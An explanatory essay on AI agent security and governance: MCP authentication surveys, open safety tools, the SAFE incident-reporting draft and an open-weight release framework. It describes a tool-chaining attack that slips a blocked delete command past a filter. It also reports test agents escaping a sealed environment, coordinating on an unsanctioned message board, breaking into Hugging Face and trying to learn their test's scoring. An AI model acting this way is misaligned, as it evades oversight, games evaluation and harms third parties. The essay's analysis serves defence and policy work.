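The Model Context Protocol (2025) changelog for March 2025 lists a new authorisation system built on OAuth, the technology behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google". OAuth lets a user give an application limited access to an account without revealing the password. The requirements apply only to servers that choose to support authorisation, and the July 2026 specification still calls authorisation "OPTIONAL" (Model Context Protocol, *Authorization*, 2026). *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and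 colleagues, 2026) is therefore misleading when it describes OAuth as mandatory from March 2025.

Some flexibility is reasonable, because a server that reports the weather doesn't need a login and a server on a laptop can get its credentials from the laptop. But the specification could have required internet servers to refuse anonymous callers unless their operators deliberately allowed them. Operators of public services would have had to change one more setting, but if an operator forgot about security, the server would still have refused anonymous callers.

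### What surveys found on real servers

Several researchers have checked what server operators do in practice. Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen* reports an early scan that found 1,862 servers on the internet, with 119 tested by hand. Zhou and colleagues examined 7,973 servers. Padilla's *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested 414 in July 2026, and Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* covers servers that organisations had left reachable from the internet.

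| Survey | Finding |
|---|---|
| Goldberg | All 119 servers listed their tools without a login |
| Zhou and colleagues | 40.55% had no authentication, 29% used fixed keys and 30.45% used OAuth |
| Padilla | 91.8% did not use OAuth |
| Wiz | About 70% listed all their tools to anonymous callers, and about 42% returned real data |

These figures disagree less than they seem to. Padilla's 91.8% includes servers protected by fixed keys, and the comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is 69.55%. Listing tools openly isn't always a fault, since a server can show its list and still refuse to run anything. Most of the open servers Zhou and colleagues examined more closely were tests or demonstrations, but one gave anyone access to more than 5,000 internal company records, including customers' names, phone numbers and addresses.

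OAuth implementations were often faulty too. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. The sample wasn't random. They could only test servers that let new applications register automatically, and they had to leave out 316 with strict company access controls, so the best-protected servers are probably missing from the results.

Automated security scanners give even more alarming numbers, but they aren't very reliable. *Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026) found that scanners labelled 96.89% of servers risky, but fewer than half of the alerts checked by hand were genuine.

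Some dangers remain even when a server checks its callers. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li et al., 2026) describes a server with one tool that runs commands and another that writes files. The command tool refuses any command that contains a delete instruction. An attacker can use the file tool to write that instruction into a script, then have the command tool run it. Each tool looks fine by itself. The researchers confirmed 19 of the 20 such combinations they tested.

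Servers can also change after a user has decided to trust them. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) compared successive versions of servers in MCP's public registry. Of the servers with more than one version, 40.6% had silently changed what they advertised, and 4.2% had kept their name but moved their connection to a different host. The protocol doesn't alert people who have already installed a server to these changes.

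### New rules and old servers

Wiz blames much of the problem on outdated servers, reporting that nearly all the exposed servers it found still used the original protocol version, which predates MCP's authorisation support. But Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* found only 8.3% of servers on that version in April 2026, and 89.4% on the version that added OAuth. The results may differ because the two companies' scanners requested different versions. A server normally agrees to the version a caller requests if it supports that version, so a scanner that requests the oldest one will record many servers as using it, even if they also support newer ones.

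In a later study, *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) requested the November 2025 version of the protocol from servers in the registry. Of the 523 that replied, 338 agreed to it and only 17 offered the original version. This supports the explanation that missing logins are probably due more to operators who never turned authorisation on than to software that lacks it.

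The July 2026 revision tightened the rules for servers that do use OAuth. When a reply identifies the login service that sent it, applications must now check that identity, which prevents an attacker from passing off one service as another. The revision also began to phase out automatic registration, which was faulty on 96.6% of the servers Zhou and colleagues tested. It changed how every connection starts, so operators had to update their servers to support it. The Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement promised at least twelve months' notice before removing old features.

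Four months later, most servers hadn't added the new protocol. Wang and colleagues followed 1,000 registry entries and could identify the protocol version of 549 in November. Of these, 72.9% supported only the older protocol, down from 79.7% of a larger group in October. Part of the fall came from old servers going offline. Among the servers whose version was visible in both months, the share fell from 78.1% to 73.1%. Only 27 of the 422 older servers in that group had added the new protocol, 16 of them under one domain name. MCP sets no date for retiring old versions, so supporting only the older one was still within the rules.

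### Sharing safety tools

Some open projects build software solely for safety. ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is a non-profit that started in February 2025 with support from companies including Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox. It provides free tools for finding and reviewing harmful content, which small websites often can't afford to build.

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models for filtering content, after testing them with ROOST. Most content filters learn one set of rules during training. A website using gpt-oss-safeguard instead writes its own policy in ordinary language, and the model applies it to each post and explains its decision. A gaming forum could allow threats between characters but ban threats against players, then change the rule without retraining the model. OpenAI warned that a filter trained on tens of thousands of good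 examples may still be more accurate, and that running a reasoning model on every post can be slow and expensive.

Hugging Face has argued that communities should write safety policies as well as run the tools. This makes sense, because a forum for cancer patients and a forum for teenagers need different rules about discussing drugs, and the members understand those needs better than a model's developer does. But a community that wants harmful material can write a permissive policy or leave the filter off.

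### Protection by default

If a user's software accepts only safetensors files, a file can't run code, no matter who wrote it. With MCP, every operator has to turn on authorisation and set it up correctly. If 95% of them did so, 50 of every 1,000 servers would still be open to anyone. Widely used software could reduce that number by making the secure setting the default, as the transformers library did with safetensors.

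Safetensors addressed an easier problem, however. Hardly anyone needs a weights file to run code, so Hugging Face could remove that ability with little loss to users. MCP exists to let AI systems act, and a tool that lets an employee delete a company's old records could also let an attacker delete its current ones. No file format or protocol can determine which deletions the company would want, so somebody has to decide who may use the tool and for what.

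Both safeguards also depend on the user wanting protection. A person who downloads a model has good reason to choose a format that can't install malware, and a company wants to keep strangers out of its database, but someone who plans to misuse an open-weight model has no reason to keep the model's safeguards.

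## Incident sharing and release thresholds for open-weight models

Companies adopted safetensors and MCP because each of them benefited. In 2026 many of the same companies attempted a more awkward agreement, on a system for telling one another when their AI agents cause damage. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, for example by running commands on a computer. More than 120 organisations joined the group that drafted the reporting system. Others proposed common limits on which models developers should publish, but competing developers have not accepted any.

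### A letter against a ban

In July 2026, US technology companies feared their government would ban Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, used his first post on X to argue against a ban. He shared an open letter signed by Meta, Microsoft, Perplexity and others, Fortune (2026) reported. Microsoft, which organised the letter, also posted it with a longer list of signatories that included OpenAI. By 2 August the letter had 235 signatories, including Amazon and the Linux Foundation, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

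Nvidia's copy of the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* argues that open weights increase competition and lower costs. It says customers can adapt a model to their needs, control their own data and avoid depending on one supplier. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) also makes a security argument. It says attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need equally capable models, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

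The letter acknowledges that open weights "carry real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and other people's modifications are hard to trace or reverse. Microsoft (2026) kept that passage in the August version. But the signatories proposed a stronger open ecosystem as the remedy, and asked policymakers to encourage frontier open models instead of restricting them. A company could sign without changing any of its plans, so the 235 signatures are very weak evidence of how any signatory would treat a dangerous model of its own, though they are good evidence that the industry disliked the idea of a ban.

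Willison thought the fear of government limits was reasonable after what happened to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Lawfare reported that in June the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The same month, Hugging Face announced that an intruder had entered its production systems, taken internal credentials and spent several days mapping the network before the security team stopped it. The intruder seemed to be an autonomous agent, but Hugging Face didn't know which model was controlling it. According to *The Courtesy Regime*, a post by harmoniousdiscourse, OpenAI admitted five days later that the agent was its own. OpenAI had been using a supposedly sealed environment to test how well two models, one public and one unreleased, could carry out cyberattacks.

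METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August after an investigation that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how OpenAI scored the test.

The break-in shows why companies might want a reporting system. For five days Hugging Face knew what had happened to its systems but not who was responsible, while another company had the records of what the agents had done. The break-in doesn't show that open weights are dangerous, because OpenAI's models were closed.

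### Who joined the Alliance

On 27 July Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group formed to build and share open tools for protecting AI systems. The Stack connects the launch with the recent release of Kimi-K3, an open-weight model close to the frontier from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cawley (2026), in *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance*, asks whether the launch was a response to the break-in. The model's release and the break-in probably both played a part. Hugging Face was a founding member of the alliance.

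The Linux Foundation's list of founding members has 37 names, including Microsoft, IBM, Cisco, Red Hat and the security company CrowdStrike. Cawley's report noted that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were missing. The main Chinese developers of open-weight models, among them Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, were also missing. OpenAI did not join even though it had signed the letter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had declined because it was concerned about people turning open-weight models into weapons, and called for mandatory safety tests for all AI models.

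These absences matter because companies with the most capable agents are likely to see new kinds of accident first. The missing American companies can also talk through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. An issue brief by the Frontier Model Forum (2026) distinguishes voluntary information sharing, which can be informal and continuous, from incident reporting, which is a formal notification. The Alliance wanted something in between, with voluntary membership but fixed duties for members.

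On 2 September, about five weeks after the launch, Nvidia handed the Alliance to the Linux Foundation, much as Anthropic had done with MCP. Nvidia sells chips to a large part of the industry, so its rivals and customers had good reason to prefer a neutral owner. OpenAI and Anthropic had still not joined. Much of what the members contributed was existing software, such as Hugging Face's safetensors and a Microsoft system in which several AI agents look for software bugs and debate their findings. Campus Technology's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) describes these contributions as separate layers of one defence.

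### What SAFE would require

The Alliance's proposal for sharing incidents is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members wrote the first draft. They published it on GitHub on 4 August as a Request for Comments and invited anyone to suggest changes (Linux Foundation, *Proposing the SAFE Working Group*, 2026). Like Steve Crocker's early notes, it was meant to start a discussion before the specification was finished.

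A member would have to report an incident in any of three situations, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026):

- An AI system enters or exploits someone else's system without permission.
- An AI system exposes confidential information.
- An AI system keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission to do so.

Members would also report some near misses. Under the draft, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", so a company would have to report an incident even if its agent mistakenly believed it was in a simulation. Otherwise, almost any escape from a test could count as a misunderstanding and go unreported.

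The company would first preserve the evidence, including the agent's prompts and actions, the versions of the model and its safeguards, the credentials the agent used and any approvals that people gave. Several deadlines then apply. Cybersecurity Dive reported the first deadline in the table, and Axios reported the others.

| Deadline | What the member does |
|---|---|
| 72 hours | Notifies customers |
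| Four business days | Sends SAFE a confidential first report |
| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary factual report, when appropriate |
| 90 days | Gives an update on repairs |

Other affected organisations should hear about an incident as soon as possible. If a company discovered on Thursday 6 August that a test agent had entered a third party's server, and the deadlines ran from that day, it would notify its customers by Sunday 9 August and SAFE by Wednesday 12 August. The public might read a factual account by 5 September, and the company would report on its repairs by 4 November.

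Some companies already have legal deadlines for reporting incidents. According to METR, California's SB 53 gives large frontier developers 15 days, and from 1 January 2027 New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours. Those laws are about catastrophic risks. SAFE would cover smaller accidents and many more organisations, including companies that only use AI agents or rent out the computers the agents run on.

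SAFE would then look for failures that recur across reports and recommend ways to prevent them. The draft's examples for unintended access include blocking all outgoing connections by default, listing the targets an agent may touch, independently checking that a test environment is isolated, and automatically stopping an agent when its permissions are unclear. OpenAI's environment was supposed to be sealed, so the independent check would probably have helped more than another rule. SAFE could also publish some recommendations as tests or settings that other companies can use directly.

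### Private reports under public rules

Anyone may comment on SAFE's rules, but the incident reports would be confidential. Openwall's lists for Linux distributors also combine public rules with private messages, and they eventually publish the details. SAFE would publish its general lessons and, in some cases, a factual report.

If SAFE sent each raw report to 120 organisations, and each independently had a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 70%. A small team would have to hold the reports instead, so the choice of team matters. The Linux Foundation says the draft calls for independent governance, so that no single vendor or part of the industry controls the findings. Government agencies could take part only as "non-controlling observers". Even observer status could make companies nervous, because an observing agency may also be able to investigate them.

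Removing a company's name from an incident report may not hide its identity, since only a few companies test unreleased models on live cyberattacks. Readers would soon have identified the company in an anonymous account of 700 agents escaping from such a test.

Gabriel Accascina, a former official at the United Nations Development Programme, warned on the website CircleID that whoever builds the system will eventually decide what counts as an incident and what remains unseen. He argues that the internet's institutions spent 20 years acquiring legitimacy they could have had from the start, and that SAFE should settle the matter while its rules are still a draft. His concern is fair, since the draft's named authors are all technology companies or foundations they support. The three reportable situations are all about security, so they wouldn't obviously include an agent that gave a patient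 dangerous advice.

### What pilots get that companies don't

SAFE's authors took NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) as a model. Pilots and other aviation workers use it to report mistakes and dangerous situations in confidence. TinyFish (2026), an online publication, compares the two systems:

| | ASRS | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | NASA, not the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates pilots | The Alliance itself |
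| Identities | NASA returns the part of the form that identifies the reporter and keeps no copy | Removing identities is a principle, with no working system yet |
| Penalties | The FAA waives fines for unintentional violations reported within ten days | No formal protection |
| Exceptions | Crimes, accidents, deliberate violations and repeat offenders | None, because there is no protection to limit |

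ASRS has received more than a million reports and has never exposed a reporter's identity, TinyFish writes. Pilots can trust NASA partly because it has no power to fine anyone and partly because it doesn't keep the reporter's name. The Alliance can fairly easily avoid keeping names too, but it cannot offer a waiver of fines, because it has no authority over regulators or courts. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, the Los Angeles Times reported, so companies know that an incident may lead to a lawsuit.

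The comparison with aviation also somewhat confuses accident investigation with ASRS. Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that the software around an agent works like a flight recorder, which experts can study after an accident. Flight recorders belong to accident investigation, which is compulsory. ASRS depends on people volunteering what they know, mostly about near misses, and excludes accidents from its protection. SAFE asks companies for the detailed evidence of an accident investigation but offers them less protection than a pilot gets for a confidential ASRS report.

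SAFE is most likely to miss reports of near misses, which are the reports that make ASRS useful. Suppose, for illustration, that a company loses 2 units if it reports an incident. If it hides the incident, it loses nothing if the secret holds and 5 units if it comes out. Hiding the incident is then the better choice only if the chance of discovery is below 40%. When an agent breaks into another company, the victim may well notice, as Hugging Face did, so reporting is often the better choice even without protection. With a near miss, nobody outside the company knows that anything happened, so hiding it is likely to be the better choice.

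The Open Secure AI Alliance is relying on the security industry's habit of sharing information about threats. Julien Soriano of Nvidia told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. But people who dislike a voluntary scheme can decline to join, so the lack of complaints is less encouraging than it sounds. In early September, the Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments. The Alliance does not appear to have adopted or changed it since, and because there is no working system yet, nobody knows how many companies would report incidents.

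### A lower bar for open weights

SAFE deals with harm after it happens, which is too late to stop the release of an open-weight model. In November 2026 Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, proposed a way to decide beforehand whether to release one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) adapts a general framework that Concordia AI had written with Shanghai AI Lab. The general framework often assumes that a developer can restrict access to a model, monitor its use and withdraw it. The new framework applies only to open-weight models at or near the frontier, so it would not cover most models on Hugging Face.

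A developer would consider four things together:

- **Deployment environment:** where people run the model, and under what rules and supervision. With open weights, the developer can't control this.
- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm, from a careless user to a well-funded criminal group.
- **Enabling capability:** what the model can do once a skilled team has removed its safeguards and trained it further.
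- **Societal resilience:** how well society can withstand the harm and recover.

A model crosses the threshold when the danger from its abilities, possible users and environment exceeds what society can absorb. The same model could therefore fall on either side of the threshold, depending on whether companies that make DNA check their orders for dangerous sequences.

Tse and colleagues want the evaluations that trigger extra precautions to be more conservative for open-weight models. Suppose a model answers 20% of dangerous biology questions with its safeguards on and 70% with them removed, and the limit is 50%. A company that offers the model only through its own service might reasonably use the lower figure, but one that publishes the weights has to use the higher figure. Once the weights are public, one professional team can strip the safeguards and upload the result, and ordinary users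 can then use the modified model without any skill. The company should also leave a margin below the limit, because it can't correct a mistake after release.

A margin also helps guard against honest measurement error. For example, a model might have a true score of 60 on a test of dangerous skills when developers have agreed not to release any model that scores above 50. If measurements follow a bell curve around the true score with a standard deviation of 10 points, a developer has about a 16% chance of measuring less than 50. If five developers each have such a model and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them judges its model safe is about 58%. Lowering the limit to 40 reduces this to about 11%, but a harmless model with a true score of 45 would then pass only 31% of the time, down from 69%.

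### Green, yellow and red

The result of the assessment puts a model in one of three zones.

| Zone | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Green | Publishes the weights, with documentation and basic safety practices |
| Yellow | Restricts the release or carries it out in stages |
| Red | Suspends or postpones the release and evaluates the model again |

In the yellow zone, a developer might give the weights only to approved researchers, or offer the model through its own service while it decides. Tse and colleagues give Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as an example. Security partners tested it first, then more people got access, and Z.AI published the full weights only after the safety evaluations were complete. This resembles OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, but with tests of the dangerous skills themselves before each step. The account comes from Z.AI itself, so it isn't independent evidence that the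 tests were good enough.

If new evidence moves a published model into the red zone, the developer can do little. The framework refers vaguely to "ecosystem-level responses", which presumably means things like asking hosting sites to remove the model and warning likely targets.

The framework also recommends more intensive checks for a model that exceeds the best closed models, and lighter ones for a model well behind them. This saves effort, but comparing each model with its predecessors lets the total risk rise gradually, as could have happened after GPT-2. Tse and colleagues therefore ask developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. The fixed red lines from the earlier framework should also help limit this rise.

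The framework's main weakness for joint action is that it has no formula for weighing the four considerations. It calls for an overall judgement and accepts that developers with different attitudes to risk will reach different conclusions about the same model. A conscientious company can still use it to organise its own decision, but two companies could both follow it sincerely and disagree about whether to publish.

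### Why the framework leaves out loss of control

The framework's list of risks covers misuse and accidents but omits loss of control, meaning an AI system that acts against its operators' wishes and that they can't stop. Tse and colleagues say they left it out because there is no substantial evidence that publishing a model's weights increases this risk compared with offering the model through a company's own service. They promise to add it if such evidence appears. The red lines they adopt from the earlier framework do include loss of control, so it could still put a model in the red zone.

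It is reasonable to focus on what open weights change, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on models whose developer controlled the weights. One plausible change is in what anyone can do after discovering a problem. OpenAI could stop its own agents, while the developer of a published model would have to persuade thousands of strangers to stop theirs. The framework makes the same point about ordinary flaws. Waiting for evidence is also riskier than usual when a release can't be undone.

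### What other proposals add

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues reviewed the practices of developers and governments in mid-2025 and found no common standard for deciding when to release an advanced model. The EU had a voluntary code of practice, and most other countries had nothing specific to open weights. Meta had released its most advanced models without a public assessment against its own safety framework. Mistral, a French developer, had published a framework for moderating user input but nothing on testing for dangerous capabilities. At a Paris summit that February, 64 signatories, not including the United States or the United Kingdom, endorsed open source AI for the public without addressing the special problems of advanced models.

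*Beyond the Binary*, by Özcan and colleagues, also recommends tiers of openness but puts more of the burden of proof on the developer, who should open a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be reduced enough. Safety institutes and other outside experts would help define thresholds and assess models, and governments would turn the standards into policy. Concordia AI and Z.AI recommend outside audits for the most capable models but leave the release decision mainly to the developer. The proposal in *Beyond the Binary* is therefore closer to a common threshold, though it would require institutions to agree across borders.

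TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, has called for model developers and open-source communities to work together more closely. According to Tse and colleagues' summary of its guidance, they should strengthen the rules on disclosing risks, define prohibited uses clearly and specify who is responsible for preventing misuse. Such rules would be useful, especially after the confusion over use policies that nobody has seen. They would settle what developers must disclose about a model, but not whether they should publish it at all.

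### Why companies will report but not wait

A company that joins SAFE can still release whatever it likes. It takes on some paperwork and legal risk, mostly after something has gone wrong, and gets warnings from other members in return. Companies can cheat by reading the shared lessons while hiding their own accidents, but the agreement still works if a few do, because each honest report is useful by itself.

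A limit on releases matters most when a developer has a better model than its rivals, which is also when the developer has the most to lose by following it. This is the social dilemma again, and the developers have no regulator or common owner who could change the payoffs. *Beyond the Binary* describes how DeepSeek updated its R1 model within months to catch up with new closed models. At that pace, a developer that waits six months for more tests may no longer have a model worth publishing.

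National rivalry makes agreement harder still. Signatories of the July letter on "American AI Leadership" presented open weights as a source of American sovereignty. Companies in either country could argue that restraint would hand the market to the other country's developers. The most detailed proposal for thresholds came from China and the largest plan for incident reports came from the United States, but no leading developer from either country helped write the other's document. Researchers in the two countries did have some contact. Concordia AI discussed its ideas at workshops in Paris and Shanghai and received comments from Stephen Casper, an American researcher.

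*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, by Casper and colleagues, describes another obstacle and lists 16 unsolved problems in areas such as training data, evaluation and monitoring. Removing dangerous material before training seems to be one of the most durable safeguards, because people can't recover a skill the model never learned. But someone can still supply the missing information when using the model. Making a trained model forget such material is much less reliable. According to Tse and colleagues, researchers have broken some of the best methods by training a model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Developers who can't agree on how dangerous a model will be after such changes will have trouble agreeing on a release threshold. They can far more easily establish that an incident has happened, such as an agent entering someone's server.

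This uncertainty is a good reason for a wide margin of safety, but it also makes it easier for a developer that wants to publish a model to argue for releasing it.

### What waiting buys

A British estimate puts open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models in cyber capability. *Beyond the Binary* cites an older estimate, made by the research group Epoch AI in 2024, of about 5 to 22 months depending on the task. The estimates measure different things, but both suggest that a dangerous capability in a closed model will appear in a downloadable one fairly soon.

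The lag depends partly on what open-weight developers choose to do. Some people overlook this when they repeat EleutherAI's old argument that there is little point in waiting because somebody else will publish. A few extra months can also be valuable if defenders use them. Anthropic's Glasswing programme suggests that defenders need more time than they are getting, since few of the reported open-source flaws had been fixed after seven months.

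Supporters of open weights reply that defenders need the models too. The Linux Foundation says that Hugging Face's staff couldn't use closed models to respond to the break-in, and could analyse and repair the damage only because they had open ones. Red Hat, which co-wrote SAFE, draws the same conclusion. This case is probably the best evidence for the letter. A company under attack can't wait days for permission to use a suitable model, and it may not want to send its stolen credentials to another company's servers.

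The example supports giving defenders models that they can run themselves, but it doesn't quite show that everyone needs the most capable model on its first day. Hugging Face could have had a private copy of a stronger model in advance, under the restricted access that the yellow zone allows. Deciding who gets a copy is difficult. Large companies with the right contacts heard about Heartbleed before others did, and a small hospital would probably be among the last to get a restricted model as well.

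The case for broad access is also stronger for hacking than for biology, since people can patch a program much faster than they can produce a vaccine. A common limit might therefore be easier to defend for biology. The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework already uses separate red lines for the two fields.

The lag could help developers set such limits. Dangerous abilities tend to appear first in closed models, so reports from their testing and use could give open-weight developers several months' warning of what their own models may soon be able to do. SAFE is meant to cover closed and open systems equally, and could be used to share those reports if it comes into operation. It would need companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to contribute, but they were still outside the Alliance in September.
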